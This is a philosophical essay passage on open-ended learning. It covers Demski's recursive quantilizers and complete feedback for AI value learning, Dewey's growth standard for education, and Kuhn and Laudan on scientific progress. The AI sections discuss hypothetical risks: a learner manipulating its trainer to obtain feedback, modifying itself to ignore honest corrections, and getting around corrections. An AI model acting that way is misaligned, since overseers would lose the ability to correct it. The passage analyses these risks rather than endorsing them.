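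Demski still doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point, partly because the risk accumulates over repeated rounds. With a 1% chance of disaster in each round, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rounds is about 63%. He suggests requiring each round to be safer than the last. If the risk started at 1% and halved every round, the total would stay below 2% however many rounds there were. But he hasn't shown that a system could meet this requirement, and the system would have to rely on its own estimates of the risk.

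Values could also drift. A bad scoring rule selects bad systems, which then propose the next scoring rule, and nothing in the process reliably corrects the error. A system may be able to settle into many consistent sets of values, most of them not ours. Suppose one system in 1,000 has harmful values, and finding a good system means selecting the best one in a million. The upper limit on the risk of selecting a harmful system is the share of harmful systems divided by the fraction selected, or 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, this limit provides no guarantee.

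Demski's last main worry comes from radical probabilism. In each round, the system rebuilds its view of good reasoning using only what the previous round produced. He sees no guarantee that a bookie can't exploit the changes between rounds.

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) compares Demski's recursive quantilizers with two other ways for a machine to act well without a fixed set of human values. It rates Demski's proposal the most promising overall, though hard to turn into code. The rating is weak support for the proposal because it assumes that each round of selection makes the systems better, which Demski couldn't establish.

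### Does a learner need all this?

In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, one reader doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. The reader also thought a simple, fixed way of interpreting feedback might be good enough. Boltzmann rationality, for example, is a crude model of human choice, but training with it could still produce a system that understands instructions sensibly, and designers could improve the method whenever it began to fail.

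Demski replied that his system should be able to use feedback at any level without needing it from people at every level. Researchers have already moved from writing values down to learning them, then to learning how to learn them. He would rather automate this process than keep adding levels by hand. He also worries that designers may misjudge how capable a system is and so notice a failure too late.

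The reader's approach is easier to test and seems the better choice while people can still check a system's work, but it is less convincing once they can't. In the rater example, somebody found the problem only by checking answers the rater had already approved.

Jérémy and his co-reviewers also question the language example. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers expect different things from different genres, so there may be no single norm of correct language for a system to approach. The reviewers suggest that superhuman language use would mean outperforming people at many tasks, each with its own norms. That would be closer to how DeepMind scored agents in XLand, and somebody would again have to choose the tasks. The objection weakens the example more than the proposal, because a learner could apply different norms in different contexts and still not fully trust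 any feedback.

The reviewers also complain that Demski doesn't define "feedback" or "process", and that he needs to clarify much further what he means by "learning" before anyone adds levels of feedback to it. This makes it hard to tell whether a system meets his requirements, and harder to tell which of two systems meets them better. A system could also accept every kind of feedback and consistently misunderstand it. Finally, the reviewers object that *Learning Normativity* presents the requirements as useful without arguing that safety depends on them.

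Demski had already addressed the question of safety in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), as the reviewers acknowledge. He gives four reasons for wanting all the requirements together:

- A flawed rule for learning values can do as much damage as a flawed statement of values, so the system should be able to correct its rules at every level.
- People make mistakes when they label data, choose a loss function or design the system, and it should be possible to recover from all of them.
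- People need to be able to forbid dangerous kinds of reasoning, but there is no rigorous theory of how a system should learn from such feedback.
- Logical induction extended learning theory to reasoners with limited computing power, and a theory of learning from feedback about hypotheses might extend it further.

The argument about human error is the most persuasive, because designers can't know in advance which of their decisions they will regret. But it shows only that being able to correct everything would be good. In the exchange about quantilizers, Demski was more interested in whether his requirements would be enough for safety than in whether they are necessary.

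### Complete feedback

In a later entry in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, Demski returned to logical induction and proposed what he calls complete feedback, in which a person training the system could add any trader to its market. Since a trader can cancel another's influence by making the opposite trades, the trainer could oppose any pattern of reasoning, including one that interprets feedback badly. Someone who can only give rewards can't do this, because no reward is evidence against the hypothesis that good behaviour is whatever earns a reward.

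Demski thinks complete feedback is necessary but not sufficient for safety, and he hasn't yet worked out the mathematics. One reader worried that a system trained for accuracy might find ways around any correction that made its predictions worse.

Future feedback creates another conflict. The system is supposed to accept all the feedback it has received, but not to trust feedback it could get by manipulating its trainer. If it trusted that feedback too, it would have an incentive to steer people, which would make its learning process riggable. But a system that judges which feedback is legitimate might mistake an honest correction for the result of manipulation, and might then modify itself to ignore such corrections in future. Demski leaves open whether one system can avoid both problems.

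## Growth as its own end: Dewey's standard for education

Demski's learner could revise almost anything it believed, but its purpose would still be to learn what people value. The American philosopher John Dewey (not the Daniel Dewey who defined value learners) wanted to judge learning without appealing to any outside purpose. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argued that education has no end beyond itself, because education is growth and growth serves only more growth.

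Because Dewey treats growth as its own end, he judges a school by how well it makes its pupils want to keep growing and gives them the means to do so.

Suppose two children take piano lessons for a year. Clara drills three examination pieces until she can play them without thinking, gets top marks and never plays again. Ruth barely passes, but she can read new music and hear her own mistakes, and she keeps playing. The examiner ranks Clara higher, but Dewey would say Ruth had the better education.

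### Growth, plasticity and habit

Dewey uses "growth" to mean the way earlier activity builds up and shapes later activity. He thinks people misunderstand growth because they measure children against adults, so they see only what a child lacks and others must supply. That view treats growth as successful only once it has finished. Adults resent being told that they have no more growing to do, and Dewey asks why we should judge children by a different standard. He regards immaturity as the ability to grow.

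Dewey defines plasticity as the ability to keep something from one experience that helps with a later difficulty. This differs from the plasticity of wax, which takes whatever shape someone presses into it. A chick pecks accurately at food within hours of hatching, while a baby needs about six months to judge whether it can reach something it sees. Dewey compares the chick's ready-made skill to a railway ticket that is good for only one route. The baby has to try many combinations of looking and reaching, and in doing so it finds methods that are useful for other tasks and learns how to learn.

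For Dewey, a habit is a skill in using one's surroundings, together with an inclination to use that skill. Surgery and careful reasoning are habits, just as walking is. He distinguishes active habits from habituation, which is just getting used to things. Irrigating a desert takes active habits, while people who put up with it as they find it have only become habituated.

Habits become routine when people stop thinking about what they are doing. Routine ends plasticity, because the person can no longer vary their response when the situation changes. Clara's three pieces are routine in this sense, however well she plays them.

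### Against aims from outside

Dewey blames much bad teaching on the idea that growth moves towards a fixed goal. Teachers who want every child to match an adult standard tend to treat the child's own impulses as a nuisance. They rely on drill and neglect the initiative that pupils will need in unfamiliar situations. Since the goal means nothing to the pupils, the teachers also have to pressure them towards it.

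A child's passing interest may be a sign of an untrained ability or may be mere fooling about, so Dewey thinks a teacher has to pay attention to where it is heading rather than let children do as they like.

This argument works better against drill than against external goals. A teacher could decide in advance that every pupil will learn to read and still rely on each child's curiosity rather than drill. Dewey's chapter gives examples of fixed goals leading to mechanical teaching, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

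By the 1930s some progressive schools, which favoured learning through experience, were treating any guidance from adults as an attack on children's freedom. In *Experience and Education* (1938), Dewey replied that some experiences are "miseducative", meaning they stop or distort later growth. An experience can make a person callous, or improve an automatic skill while leaving them in a rut. It can be enjoyable yet encourage carelessness. Lively experiences can also be so disconnected that the person learns nothing they can build on.

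Every experience has some lasting effect, so a lasting effect alone doesn't make an experience educative. A spoilt child, for example, has learned to expect others to give in, and avoids anything that takes effort. Dewey wants the teacher, who has more experience, to judge whether a child's present attitudes will help or hinder further growth.

That judgement is hard to make in time. Clara might take up the piano again at forty and find that the drilled technique is just what she needs. The criterion doesn't specify when to decide which child had the better year. *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's* (Emerson and Ayim, 1980) presents opposing papers on Dewey. Even Goldwin Emerson, the more sympathetic of the two, concedes that the principle may let us identify educative growth only after it has happened.

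### Can a burglar grow?

The best-known objection is that a person can grow in a bad direction. A burglar may become an expert through practice, so a standard for education apparently needs to specify a direction as well as growth.

Dewey accepts that a person can become more efficient as a burglar, a gangster or a corrupt politician. He says we must ask how this affects growth in general, and whether it creates the conditions for further growth or cuts the person off from opportunities to grow in new directions. He leaves the answer to his readers, but says that development in one line is educative when, and only when, it leads to continuing growth.

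He presumably expects them to conclude that burglary prevents more growth than it makes possible, since a burglar has to hide from people and may go to prison. But a more talented burglar might avoid both problems.

Maryann Ayim, who wrote the critical half of the 1980 exchange, describes such a thief, who studies business and computing to defraud companies. Her thefts are so profitable that she no longer needs a job and has time for Anselm's argument for the existence of God. She joins a corporation of thieves, Heist and Company, which offers pensions, unemployment insurance and rehabilitation for members who have stopped stealing. As examples of moral growth, Ayim cites Robin Hood and people who steal mistreated animals to give them better homes.

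The moral examples are the weakest, because they suggest that some thefts are justified, not that a person can grow morally by committing unjustified ones. The other examples are harder for Dewey to answer. He could say that robbing people causes callousness, which he lists among the effects of miseducative experience. But a good fraudster may be extremely sensitive to what her victims think and feel, and her lack of concern for them doesn't obviously make her any worse at learning.

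Ayim also argues that the test would exclude respectable pursuits. All growth takes time, so a person who devotes herself to intellectual work will stunt her growth as a pickpocket. If burglary is bad because it limits other kinds of growth, then intellectual work is bad for the same reason.

Dewey has a partial answer to this. Ten years of mathematics leave a person with less time for picking pockets, but they don't destroy the ability to learn how. He is asking about attitudes and habits, and an attitude such as contempt for anything new can block learning however much time a person has. But Dewey also says that anyone who becomes a lawyer or a physician grows more responsive to some things and relatively immune to others. Almost every serious choice therefore opens some paths and closes others. The criterion can rank two courses of learning if one keeps open everything the other does and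 more, but otherwise somebody has to decide which paths matter.

Emerson replies to Ayim that burglary is parasitic. A burglar succeeds only because most people are trusting and behave responsibly, and for Dewey only what is good for society can be good growth for the individual. This excludes Heist and Company by counting the harm to everyone else, though the thief's own learning could continue as before.

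The test can also fail in the opposite direction. A teacher who runs an illegal school in a dictatorship has to live in secret, can trust few people and may spend years in prison, so her work cuts her off from many opportunities to grow. A colleague who obeys the authorities keeps his post, his library and his right to travel. If we look only at each person's own future growth, the obedient colleague may do better. To reach the opposite verdict, we have to count what her pupils learn or object to the society that punishes her.

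### A social ideal behind the standard

Many of Dewey's defenders avoid the problem by how they define growth. Emerson (1975) surveys several of them in *John Dewey's Concept of Growth in Education*. George Axtelle and Joe Burnett accept that a criminal can grow, but only in "a non-Deweyan sense". George Geiger assumes that growth in Dewey's sense is full and balanced, so partial or distorted growth doesn't count. Emerson objects that applying these definitions requires a standard for telling balanced growth from distorted growth, which is what the critics had asked for.

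Richard Rorty, a later philosopher in Dewey's pragmatist tradition, thought that asking for a criterion was a mistake. According to Ralston, in *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal* (2011), Rorty held that any criterion we could give now would shrink the future to the size of the present. This position is consistent and fits open-ended learning well, but someone who adopts it has no basis for saying that Clara's lessons were worse than Ruth's.

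Naoko Saito takes a middle view, arguing that growth can have no final end and still rule some things out. She reads Dewey alongside the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson, who saw perfection as a process of becoming. Ralston thinks her view answers the critics who demand a final end, but he complains that it gives teachers no practical guidance for the classroom.

Dewey's biographer Alan Ryan suggests that democracy supplies the missing criterion. *Democracy and Education* treats growth as partly social, because a child who depends on others relies on a strong ability to respond to them. If growth includes becoming better able to share experience with others, and if everybody's growth counts, then the thief fails because she treats her victims only as sources of income, while the teacher in the dictatorship passes because she enlarges what her pupils can do.

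This seems the best reading of Dewey, but it no longer judges learning purely by whether it leads to more learning, because it needs a separate reason to count everyone's growth. Dewey says that we should prefer democracy because it gives more people a better quality of experience. If "better" means "leading to more growth", the argument is circular, and a thief who cares only about her own growth has no reason to accept it. If it means something else, such as kindness or freedom, the argument depends on that value instead of on growth.

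Hildreth (2011), in *What Good is Growth?*, argues that Dewey gives citizens criteria for judging schools, rather than fixed ends that experts impose. This makes the standard easier to correct, because the people affected can discuss what a school is doing to its pupils and change their minds. But Ralston warns that people who design a curriculum to promote growth can steer pupils towards the society they prefer, and so limit the pupils' freedom to grow in other directions.

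Ayim prefers a fixed goal and favours the account of Charles Peirce, another founder of pragmatism, who held that inquiry aims at truth. She argues that a fixed goal need not make inquirers' methods rigid, since they must test every belief against experience and be ready to give it up. Emerson replies that Dewey valued truth and scientific method just as much. Ayim still seems right that a fixed goal is compatible with a flexible method. But the goal of truth wouldn't rule out her thief either, since a fraudster can be a scrupulous researcher.

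### Scientific progress without a destination

Two philosophers have tried to explain scientific progress without appealing to a goal, though science looks like the clearest case of learning that has one. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described most research as puzzle-solving within a paradigm, a shared set of achievements that shows scientists which problems are worth tackling and what a solution looks like. When enough important puzzles resist solution, a rival paradigm may replace the old one.

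Kuhn compared this process to Darwinian evolution, in which species become better adapted without heading towards a perfect form. Science likewise moves away from earlier states rather than towards a truth fixed in advance. In a 1969 postscript, he listed signs that would usually let an outsider tell a later theory from an earlier one, including more accurate predictions, especially numerical ones, and a larger number of different problems solved. A change of fashion alone would not reliably bring these improvements.

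The main objection is that a new paradigm also changes what counts as a problem. Kuhn's example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Their theory held that all metals contained phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. The new chemistry of oxygen abandoned this explanation and for a long time had no replacement. The winners of a revolution decide which losses matter and write the textbooks, and Kuhn asked whether they would ever describe their victory as anything less than progress. His list of improvements answers the objection well where both sides care about the same predictions, but less well where they disagree about what needs explaining.

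Larry Laudan tried to make the comparison more exact in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He measured a theory's effectiveness by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the difficulties it creates. These difficulties include anomalies, such as observations that a rival explains and the theory doesn't, and conceptual problems, such as contradictions. In his view, science progresses when later theories are more effective than earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to the truth.

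Suppose all problems are equally important. If an old theory solves 10 problems and creates 3 difficulties, it scores 7. If a new theory solves 12 problems but creates 7 difficulties, it scores 5. Replacing the old theory with the new one would not be progress, even though the new one solves more problems.

But people can count the same problems in different ways. If one of the new theory's 12 solutions explains the orbits of four planets, somebody might count it as four solutions. The new theory then has 15 solutions and a score of 8, which reverses the verdict. Weighting problems by importance raises the same difficulty.

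Laudan also allows a problem to rest on a false belief. Alexander Bird objects to this in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), using the example of medieval scholars who wrongly believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. Someone who explained this to their satisfaction would have solved a problem by Laudan's standard. Laudan could answer that a later theory will do better once people test the claim. But that improvement seems to depend on finding out what diamonds are really like, which was the goal he had hoped to do without.

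### Learning that continues and learning whose results are good

A laboratory developing poisons could make progress by either Kuhn's or Laudan's account, since it could predict doses more accurately every year and solve more problems than it created. This is not an objection to Kuhn or Laudan, who set out to explain progress in knowledge. But Dewey wanted growth to be the standard for education as a whole, including moral education.

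Dewey's standard is good at identifying learning that defeats itself. It lets us fault a lesson that makes pupils hate reading, or training that leaves a surgeon unable to cope with an unfamiliar injury, without listing the books the pupils should read or the injuries the surgeon will meet. This is an advantage over an examination, which can reward both kinds of teaching.

But whether learning continues is a separate question from whether its results are good. The poison laboratory may go on learning for decades, and without Dewey's democratic ideal, we can object only if its work happens to block other learning. Rewards for curiosity have a similar flaw, since they are given regardless of what the learner learns.

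Learning can also have excellent results even if it then stops. Someone might take a first-aid course one afternoon, save a stranger's life the following week and never study medicine again. The course was worth taking because it helped her save a life, though Dewey could say, perhaps rightly, that it would have been better still if it had left her wanting to know more.

The best argument for connecting the two questions is that Dewey's concept of growth includes openness to ideas that might change one's purposes. A chemist at the poison laboratory who keeps learning in this sense might listen to the victims' families and resign. Continued learning thus gives people a chance to discover that its results are bad. But the chemist could also fully understand the families and still go back to work.
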